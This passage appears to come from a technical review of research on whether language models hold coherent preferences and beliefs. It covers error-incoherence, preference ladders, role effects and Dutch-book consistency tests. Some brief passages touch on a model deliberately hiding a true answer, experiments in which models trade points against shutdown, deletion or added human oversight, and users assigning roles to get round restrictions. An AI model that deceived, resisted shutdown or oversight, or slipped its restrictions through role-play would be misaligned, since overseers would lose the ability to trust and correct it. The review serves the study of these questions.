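The score can rise with model size even if larger models change their answers less. Suppose a small model is always wrong on 50 of 100 two-answer questions and right 80% of the time on the other 50. Its total variance is 8 and its total error is 60, so it scores 0.13. A larger model is right 95% of the time on all 100 questions. Its total variance is 4.75 and its total error is 5, so it scores 0.95.

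Graham and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analysed the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for each family. Besides error-incoherence, they calculated four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they are all the same and grows as they spread out;
- how often two answers to the same question differ;
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one;
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

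All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, on both GPQA and MMLU. But in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the largest model had higher error-incoherence than the smallest on the hardest MMLU questions. The larger models contradicted themselves less often, but variation caused a larger share of their remaining mistakes. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs the rate of contradictions. Error-incoherence has narrower uses, such as judging whether asking again would fix a mistake.

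### The synthetic optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. The steepest direction curved 50 times as sharply as the shallowest, which makes it hard to head straight for b. The optimizer produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, always moving downhill by the same small distance. Models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict each step from the current position, with both written out as digits.

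The researchers then started each model from 4,096 random positions and had it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance measured differences between starting points rather than between repeated runs from the same point. Error-incoherence rose as the paths grew longer. Larger models ended nearer the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

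### Criticism and revision

The LessWrong user RobertM disputes that conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that a small model that stops short of the lowest point lacks the ability to get there, which is different from aiming at another point. The objection applies to the whole measure, because bias includes every mistake that a system repeats. A model that has learned a false date and one that deliberately hides the true date both give the wrong date every time, so both score 0.

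RobertM also argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions, and he regards the increases for Qwen3 as noise. He softened this claim after another user, David Johnston, objected. He accepts that the paper could fairly have reported the result on longer tasks.

The authors replied that two of their three lines of evidence on intelligence, the survey and the synthetic optimizer, show a clear rise, and that only the language model results are mixed. But those two are the weakest basis for a claim about large language models, because the survey records opinions and the optimizer experiment uses tiny models on a single mathematical problem. The language model results support the modest claim that greater size does not reliably lower error-incoherence on hard questions.

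Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory. They describe language models as dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and point out that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM replies, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces them. Hägele and colleagues agree that almost every useful property is rare in this sense and takes work to instil. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to learn the right goal before it learns to pursue goals consistently, or the reverse.

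A commenter under the same post brought up games in which the best strategy is to vary one's moves. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, is deliberately unpredictable. This does not undermine the published results, which come from tasks with a fixed target, but it limits where the measure makes sense.

The measure's name changed because of the criticism. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls it "incoherence" in the abstract published by the machine-learning conference ICLR and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. A co-author explained under RobertM's post that "coherence" had caused confusion because it can also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single run. In the revised blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks as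 their most robust finding. They still take the results as some evidence that future failures will look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Later models and a different measure

Graham and colleagues tested variation between runs in 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 from 2026, but they used a different measure. They asked 175 short questions 20 times each, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They chose questions with one clear reading and high stakes or an obvious answer, because a coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it is indifferent. Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the 16 models tested, sorted each set of 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The score is the entropy of those groups,

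H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible, 0.20 if one of the 20 contradicts the rest, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. No answer key is needed, so the measure also works for questions about a model's own aims.

The 16 models averaged 0.06, and each held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, following other researchers' recipe, scored 0.89. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Its score on a test of school mathematics also fell by 16 percentage points, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability.

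Graham and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove a model is coherent, since they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse. Their results show that recent models seldom contradict themselves on clear questions, but not whether error-incoherence still rises with long reasoning in these models. Testing that would require harder tasks with known answers.

### Erratic answers and consistent orderings

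Error-incoherence and the tests for an ordering can give opposite results for the same system. If a model doesn't know which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, its guess may vary from run to run, yet it may always choose repairing a program over summarising a report, and summarising a report over translating a letter. Its preferences among the three jobs may then be perfectly ordered even though its errors are erratic.

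A model can also contradict itself and still have an error-incoherence of 0. Suppose that on every run it answers that city A has more people than city B, B more than C, and C more than A. No ranking of the cities fits these answers, so at least one must be wrong. But the answers are the same on every run, so their variance is zero, and so is the model's error-incoherence.

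## Changing the options and the context, including unfamiliar inputs

A ranking that fits a system's recorded choices may not predict its choices among new options or in new contexts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scores fitted to the choices of seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. But every option in a held-out pair already had a score from its other comparisons. A fit like this provides no score for an option outside the original set, and it doesn't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the language or role changed.

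Researchers can test an ordering further by changing the options or the context and checking whether the system's choices respond as they should. The table lists seven changes, roughly from the easiest to the hardest for a system to handle. In the example, the system has chosen 1,000 malaria nets over restoring a library.

| Change | Example | Coherent response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | Nets |
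| Language | The same question in Japanese | Nets |
| Conversation history | The same question after a chat about cooking | Nets |
| Assigned role | The same question to the system as a "librarian" | Depends on what the role implies |
| Graded version | 1,500 nets instead of 1,000 | Nets, at least as often as before |
| New category | A choice between two research projects | The same priorities, such as lives over heritage |
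| Situation unlike the training data | Two repairs in a simulated colony with invented needs | The same priorities, applied to the new facts |

A failure on a new category is harder to interpret than a failure on a paraphrase, because the researcher needs a theory of what the earlier choices imply. With a paraphrase, the researcher only has to establish that the meaning is the same.

### Paraphrases, languages and earlier conversation

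In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The larger models were fairly consistent in all four comparisons. People also answered the paraphrases and related questions, and the larger models were at least as consistent as they were. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

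Moore and colleagues also found that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, were more consistent than the finished versions. This may be partly because the measure compares the probabilities of the answers. A model whose probability of answering "yes" stays between 45% and 55% across different wordings scores well, even if its more likely answer switches between "yes" and "no".

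Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The results depended more on which model they asked than on how they worded the prompt.

Earlier conversation can have larger effects. Song and colleagues found that showing models their own recent choices roughly halved the number of transitivity tests they passed. Moore and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kovač and colleagues in which inserting random paragraphs changed the values that models reported. A test of this effect should use earlier conversation that gives the system no reason to change its mind. For example, if the user has just mentioned that the village already has enough nets, it is sensible for the system to switch to the library.

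### Ratings, choices and free answers

A test can also vary the form of the answer. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them when they were shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It then chose between that answer and the prewritten responses.

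In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its direct comparisons. The model's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. The rating and the choices conflict, because the same ranking of the responses should produce both. The model's own answer doesn't necessarily conflict with either, since the model might choose it over every response on the list.

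Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counting as half. The relation between ratings and choices met all statistical requirements in 10 configurations. Option order significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it.

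All 17 configurations that qualified for the last test preferred their own answers to prewritten ones. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each comparison +1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the prewritten one in both, and 0 if it switched. The median score was 0.79. For example, a model would get this score if it picked its own answer in 85% of comparisons, the prewritten one in 6%, and switched in 9%. The preference may come from style or detail, so it does not show that the answers express stable values.

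To compare values across the three tasks, the researchers used programs that label text with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. One program found no values in 47% of the free answers, while another found several in 96% of them. No configuration had enough labelled text in all four sets of situations to meet the researchers' requirements, so the study does not establish whether free answers express the same values as ratings and choices.

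### Graded versions of an option

If a system prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best. In an example from their slides, the middle rung is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

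The researchers took the middle rungs from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. After human reviewers had marked 35 of the 146 draft ladders for revision, GPT-5.5 audited the full set in three ways:

- **Pairs:** GPT-5.5 chose between every two rungs, in both orders. The 123 ladders on which it agreed with the intended order at least 95% of the time passed.
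- **Property:** GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended property. The researchers dropped 22 ladders with strong evidence of a fault in at least four of the six steps, which left 124.
- **Ranking:** GPT-5.5 put all seven rungs in order from a shuffled list. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. Each model then compared every rung with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair and ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each ladder and outside statement. Strict monotonicity is the share of curves in which the rate of picking the rung never falls:

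p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

When the alternative was saving one alligator from death, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve failed because the model picked the happiness statement less often at rung 4 than at rung 3, and less often at rung 7 than at rung 6.

Ajayi and colleagues also used two looser measures. The first is the R² of an isotonic regression, which is the share of the variation explained by the closest curve that never falls. For example, the rates 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 fail the strict test because of one small dip, but their R² is 0.997. The published R² uses a falling curve instead if that fits better, so a steady trend in the wrong direction also scores well. The second measure, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks for a statistically significant upward trend in the individual answers.

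| Model | Reasoning | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% |
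| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% |

Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% across all 16 configurations. But when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time, so disagreement about the order of the rungs can't explain most of the failures. Reasoning raised every GPT-5.4 model's score but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models on the outputs of larger ones makes them more coherent, but they did not test this.

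A separate test checked whether a rung's position helps to predict choices. For each ladder and model, the researchers fitted

P(model picks the rung) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c),

where t is the number of the rung, β is the effect of moving up one rung, and γ_c allows for the appeal of outside statement c. The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, and α sets the starting level. They fitted the formula to 80% of the pairs of rungs and outside statements and used it to predict the rest.

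The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that the formula gives a higher prediction for a random answer in which the model picked the rung than for a random answer in which it picked the outside statement. The AUC averaged 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the rung numbers, so the models' choices do respond to the rungs. But the held-out pairs came from the same ladders and used the same outside statements, so this did not test the formula on unfamiliar options.

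The study also found that strict monotonicity without reasoning averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. The researchers attribute this difference partly to disagreement in the training text. But the study had only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion, so a few awkward statements could account for the differences between subjects.

### How much the strict test proves

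Sampling noise can make a coherent system fail the strict test. Suppose a system's true win rates on two neighbouring rungs are 0.60 and 0.65. With 20 independent answers per rung, the higher rung will win fewer times than the lower one in about 31% of experiments. If the true rates rise by 0.05 at each of the six steps, the system will pass on at most about 0.69⁶ = 11% of curves, even though its true rates are perfectly ordered.

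This calculation doesn't apply directly to the published scores, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero. Without reasoning, a model will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so the 20 trials are mostly repeats of two prompts, one for each order. Most win rates will then be 0, 0.5 or 1. A reversal is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it may exaggerate a tiny difference. If the probability of picking the rung falls from 51% to 49% in both orders, the measured win rate falls from 1 to 0. With reasoning, rounding differences allow more variation even at temperature zero.

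Temperature zero also affects the looser measures. A curve of 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 has an isotonic R² of 0.90, although the dip may reflect a slight change in one presentation order. The trend test treats the 140 answers behind a curve as independent, but they may come from only 14 distinct prompts, so the test can find a significant trend too easily. The result would be clearer if the experiment used the temperature people use and compared the reversals with simulations from a curve that never falls.

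A flat curve passes the strict test but has no rising trend. If a model always prefers ending a war to any amount of happiness, happiness has a win rate of 0 on every rung. That is coherent, but it is little evidence of whether the model can rank degrees of happiness. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% showed a significant rise, so at least 22% passed without one. The paper describes the model's average curve as notably flat. GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning had nearly the same strict score and a significant rise on 79.1% of curves, which is better evidence of coherence.

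Flatter curves may also explain part of the benefit of reasoning for GPT-5.4, since the share of curves with a significant rise fell in all three model sizes. The prediction test gives mixed evidence of a real improvement. With reasoning, the difference between the AUC and the AUC for shuffled rungs grew from 0.24 to 0.26 for Nano and from 0.18 to 0.22 for the standard model, but fell from 0.26 to 0.25 for Mini.

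A dip in the win rate is a cycle only if the rate falls from above one half to below it. If a model picks rung 3 over an outside statement 90% of the time and rung 4 over it 80% of the time, it still prefers both rungs to the statement. Since the model also prefers rung 4 to rung 3, the dip violates strong stochastic transitivity, but a model with a single ordering can produce this violation if some options are noisier than others.

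### Using language models to build and judge the test

Using language models to write and check hundreds of graded statements saves people a lot of time, but it may have favoured some of the models tested. Opus 4.6 wrote most of the rungs and got the highest strict score, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to rank. GPT-5.5 selected the ladders, which might favour the related GPT-5.4 models. If so, the advantage shows only in direct comparisons between rungs, where five of the six GPT-5.4 configurations beat the 97.3% average. Five of the six were below average in strict monotonicity.

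The property check gives less assurance than the number of ladders kept suggests. Only nine of the 146 drafts passed, and 115 had inconclusive results. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones because they wanted strong evidence of a fault before discarding a ladder, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had inconclusive results. The same model made all three checks, so it could have overlooked the same fault each time.

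A possible fault in the happiness ladder is that a model could react to the style and detail of the rungs as well as to the intensity of the feeling. The middle rung is a short sentence that could describe any degree of happiness, while the rungs on either side are longer and more precise. The top rung mentions involuntary tears.

The audit would be more convincing with judges from several developers, a sample of people, and a set of control ladders whose rungs differ only in a number. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes such as receiving $1, $100 or $10,000 because they wanted differences in quality. But hardly anyone would dispute the order of those sums, and the wording would stay the same at every rung. If a model also showed reversals on these ladders, faulty wording could not explain them.

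### Trade-offs that affect the AI system

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) varied the intensity of consequences for the AI system itself. Models were told to maximise their points in a game where they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time. The intensity ran from 0 (no consequence) to 10, with 50 answers at each level.

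The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the rate of picking 3. If the log-odds are β₀ + β₁ × intensity, the switch point, where the model picks 3 half the time, is −β₀/β₁. With β₀ = 3 and β₁ = −0.5, for example, the model would usually give up the extra point once the penalty's intensity exceeded 6.

Intensity had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of a model and a consequence, and 15 of the 48 had a switch point within the range tested. The researchers classified only five as showing meaningful coherence (the paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure) and found no trade-off in 26. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

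That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A model that picks 3 at every intensity makes no trade-off, but it isn't incoherent, because it is following the goal in the prompt and its choices fit an ordering in which points always come first. A model would give better evidence of incoherence if it avoided a mild penalty but accepted a severe one, or if it avoided the option at intensity 0, when there is no penalty. A model might also respond erratically because it is unclear what a shutdown of intensity 5 means.

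### Showing that an input is unfamiliar

Without access to the training data, outsiders usually can't prove that an input is out-of-distribution, but they can argue for it in several ways.

One way to give a model unfamiliar inputs is to invent the options. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, about Tenits and Tanas, two fictional currencies of equal value. Some prompts added that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and others reversed the names. The models then chose between a lottery paying 10 units of either currency and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one of them. They chose the certain payment more often when it was in the currency people had reportedly preferred, though the effect shrank as the payment fell.

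In a second experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people value Tenits more. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen. The researchers reversed the names so they could separate this effect from any appeal of the names themselves. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) looks for such appeal by relating models' choices among names and numbers to features such as length, position and whether a name starts with a vowel.

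An invented name does not make the whole situation new. The training data of both models probably contained many choices between a lottery and a certain payment. A researcher should therefore state which of the words, the facts and the structure of the decision are unfamiliar.

Events after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, are another source of unfamiliar inputs. A model whose data ends in January can't have read about a law passed in June. The researcher has to turn off web search and describe the law in the prompt. The law may still be familiar if the developer updated the model after the stated cutoff, or if the law resembles older ones that people have debated at length.

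Simulated worlds give the researcher more control over structure. The researcher could use a program to create a colony where light is poisonous, cold heals and supplies decay at random rates, then ask the system which shelter to repair. Changing one rule at a time can make the better option look worse by ordinary standards. A system that saves lives in familiar cases should then choose the colder, darker shelter. But a wrong choice could also come from misunderstanding the rules, so the researcher should first check that the system can predict what each repair would do.

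Researchers can directly search the training data of some open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Searching for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations, so they should also search for passages with a similar meaning. They can then sort options by how many close matches they have and check whether coherence declines as matches become rarer. The result may not carry over to larger models whose training data is secret.

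### Predicting choices in unseen categories

A researcher can test whether an AI system's preferences extend to a new category by fitting them on some categories and predicting the system's choices in others. A new option has no fitted score, so the researcher has to predict one from its features, such as the number of people it helps, the harm it causes and the effort it takes.

Suppose the data cover charity, work tasks and travel, and the unseen category is medical research. The procedure would be:

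1. Collect repeated choices in all four categories, with both orders of the options.
2. Use only charity, work and travel to estimate how much weight the system gives to each feature.
3. Fix the weights and predict the choices between medical projects.
4. Compare the predictions with chance, with weights fitted to another model's choices, and with the best score that noise allows.
5. Repeat the procedure with each of the other categories left out in turn.

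The comparison with another model matters because most systems would prefer curing a disease to curing a headache. Weights that predict every model's choices equally well reveal little about the preferences of the model being tested.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, predicted a model's preferences from its internal state instead of a list of features. They fitted scores to the model's choices among thousands of tasks in 14 topics, then trained a linear probe on the internal state to predict those scores. When they left each topic out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, its predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.83 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.87 for Qwen 3.5 122B, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 when training included all topics. Most of the predictive power therefore carried over to new topics. The probe also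 outperformed one trained on a separate program's representation of the text, by a wider margin on new topics.

Noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. If a system picks A over B 70% of the time, the best prediction of a single answer is always A, and it will be right 70% of the time. For a set of pairs, the noise ceiling is

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability of picking the first-named option in each pair. If half the pairs have a p of 70% and half have 95%, the ceiling is 82.5%. A method with 78% accuracy has then achieved 28 of the possible 32.5 points above chance, or 86%.

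The researcher has to estimate p, and a careless estimate makes the ceiling look too high. If a system picks between two options at random, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common answer in ten repeats will make up 62% of them on average. A safer method is to find the more common answer in half of the repeats and count how often it appears in the other half. This tends to underestimate the ceiling slightly, because the option the system is less likely to choose is sometimes the more common one in the first half.

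The ceiling is higher for predictions of the majority choice, because the majority of many answers is more stable than a single answer. At temperature zero, the ceiling is close to 100% for models that answer immediately, even if their preferences are weak. A report should therefore state the temperature and whether the predictions are for single answers or majority choices.

A system may be coherent even when predictions fall well below the ceiling, because the list of features may have left out something that matters in the new category, such as the risk of side effects. To check this, the researcher can fit an ordering to the medical choices alone. If one fits well, the system's choices are orderly within that category, and either the list of features was inadequate or the system's priorities changed. If none fits, the case for incoherence is stronger.

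### The model or the character it plays

A language model's choices may change when it plays a different character, such as a villain or a pirate. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six other characters that they set up with prompts. The task scores of an "evil" character had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the two mostly ranked the tasks differently.

The characters' internal representations overlapped more than their choices did. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's scores with a correlation of 0.24. The researchers also altered Gemma's internal state by adding the probe's weights while it read one task and subtracting them while it read the other. The share of trials in which a character picked the boosted task, averaged over six characters, ranged from about 5% to 95% depending on the direction and strength of the change.

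This suggests that characters share some of the mechanisms they use to choose, but not their preferences. The researchers found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underlying all the characters. The evidence for shared mechanisms is limited, because the same intervention did not control choices in Qwen, and the probe's predictions did not carry over between Qwen's default assistant and a version trained to be sadistic.

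One argument for testing a system within a single fixed role is that a role can legitimately change what the system is supposed to prefer. An actor who plays a murderer one night and a priest the next doesn't have incoherent values. Combining answers from several roles can also produce the pattern that Chawla and colleagues attribute to a mixture of orderings, even if the system ranks options consistently within each role. And if people will only use the system as a tax adviser, its choices in other roles may be irrelevant to them.

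Testing across roles is useful because users and companies often assign roles, sometimes to get round a restriction. Testing a single role can't show whether a system refuses to help with poisoning in every character or only as the default assistant. If the system has an aim of its own, that aim should also appear when it plays characters with no reason to share it. Gilg and colleagues warn that a detector for harmful behaviour may fail on one character if it was trained on another.

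Researchers should test within a role first, because differences between roles are hard to interpret until they know how much the system's choices vary within each one. Suppose a system makes the same choice on 90% of pairs when a researcher repeats the test in the same role, but on only 75% when the role changes from pharmacist to pirate. The change of role then accounts for about 15 points of disagreement. Whether this is incoherence depends on which choices changed. The system can reasonably prefer rum to tea when playing a pirate, but it should not recommend a fatal dose in either role.

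Researchers should therefore write down, before the test, which preferences a role ought to change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) partly does this by giving 23 characters instructions that specify different priorities, such as equality and the environment, and including a control without such instructions. Because the priorities are explicit, a researcher can check whether each character's choices follow them. Preferences that no instruction mentions should stay close to the control's.

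## Checking beliefs and stated aims against choices

A system's choices can fit a single preference ordering and still conflict with its stated beliefs and aims. For example, a medical assistant might put the probability of heart disease at 10%, state that a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, and then diagnose heart disease. By its own estimate, that diagnosis is nine times as likely to be wrong as ruling the disease out. A researcher should check that the system's beliefs are consistent with each other before comparing them with its choices.

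### Betting against stated probabilities

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and will bet at those odds. Someone can sell it one ticket for 0.30 that pays 0.50 if it rains and another for 0.25 that pays 0.50 if it doesn't. The system pays 0.55 and gets back 0.50 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

Andrews proposes testing language models using de Finetti's theorem, under which a Dutch book (a set of bets that is sure to lose money) exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if no probability distribution fits them all. A researcher can therefore test for coherence by searching for a Dutch book, without waiting to see which events happen.

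A linear program can do the search. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event i, positive to bet on the event and negative to bet against it. If the system's probability for the event is pᵢ, the bettor's profit in a given state of the world is

Profit = Σᵢ bᵢ (1ᵢ − pᵢ),

where 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the stakes that make the smallest profit across all states as large as possible, while the sizes of the stakes add up to no more than 1. The result is the largest sure loss per unit staked. In the rain example, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event:

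- **Rain:** −0.5 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.05
- **No rain:** −0.5 × (0 − 0.6) − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

The sure loss can also be defined without bets. It is the smallest amount such that changing each probability by no more than that amount can make the whole set coherent. In the rain example, lowering each probability by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45. Because the correction is spread across the events, the sure loss depends on how many there are. If ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, have probabilities that add up to 1.1, the sure loss is only 0.01, although the excess is the same as in the rain example. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the same set of questions.

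Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set. They draw on a theorem by Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting its true beliefs. For any such rule, if distance is defined to match it, the nearest coherent forecast gets a lower penalty than the incoherent one whatever happens. Under squared error, the forecast of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain has a penalty of 0.410 if it rains and 0.610 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.55 and 0.45, has penalties of 0.405 and 0.605, which are 0.005 lower in each case.

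### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Paleka and colleagues measured a guaranteed improvement of this kind in a 2025 study that Andrews describes. They asked language models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation, or two events separately and together. Even models that reasoned at length gave substantially inconsistent forecasts. More consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, which is useful because consistency, unlike accuracy, can be checked before the outcome is known.

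Training for accuracy may also improve consistency. In another 2025 study that Andrews cites, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of past forecasting questions. Its violations on the consistency tests by Paleka and colleagues decreased, although the training did not target consistency.

A forecaster's current probability should also equal the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning a new fact. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has high blood sugar, and that the chance of diabetes is 60% if blood sugar is high and 10% if it isn't. Before the blood test, its probability of diabetes should be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If it answers 25%, its answers are inconsistent by ten percentage points.

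Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this check on four medical tasks. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a standard statistical method trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best.

### Whether next-word prediction rules out coherence

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that such violations are unavoidable in a system that works by predicting the next word. Suppose events A and B can't both happen. When a researcher asks how likely each event is, the model divides its token probabilities among three sets of answers, each of which is coherent:

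| Share of token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, but only 30% for "A or B", because the two sets of answers that agree on 30% have a combined share of 60%. If tickets pay $100, the model would buy a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel out, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure which row was right could avoid this by averaging the rows, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%.

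Goldstein's argument that preferences must be cyclic has the same structure. It relies on a mixture of orderings whose majorities form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

The argument depends on three main assumptions: the token probabilities for different questions reflect one consistent view of the events, the model is unsure which number to state, and each question comes in a fresh conversation. The second assumption is the weakest. If one coherent set of answers had more than half the token probability, the model's most likely answers would all come from that set, so they would be coherent. Goldstein replies that training on varied text keeps the probabilities spread out. But nothing about next-word prediction prevents a model that reasons before answering from writing out the three possibilities, averaging them and answering "21%" with near certainty. When Graham and colleagues asked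 clear questions 20 times each, recent models held a single position on most of them, which suggests that the models' uncertainty about what to answer often disappears.

The argument is also weaker if the model draws its answers at random. Any single set of answers may then be incoherent, but under Goldstein's assumptions the average of many answers would be 21%, 25% and 46%, so the contradictions would be noise around coherent beliefs.

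An experiment could test this by asking for each of the three probabilities 50 times in fresh conversations. If the most common answers were incoherent but the averages were coherent, Goldstein's mechanism would be a good explanation. If the averages were also incoherent, the model would not have the consistent view that the argument requires, and the incoherence would need another explanation.

Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid the problem within one conversation by fitting each answer to the earlier ones. But in tests by Song and colleagues, seeing earlier answers made models' choices less consistent.

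### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

A system may state coherent probabilities that have nothing to do with how it acts. Yamin and colleagues tested this connection using diagnoses of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models were GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each model gave a probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

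The researchers checked whether a model's decisions contained information that its stated probabilities left out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill. If half of the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill, compared with a tenth of those it clears, its decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. An agent that based its decisions only on that probability could not do this, whatever its aims.

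All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but some of the failures were tiny. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed on diabetes with a reduction of 0.00%.

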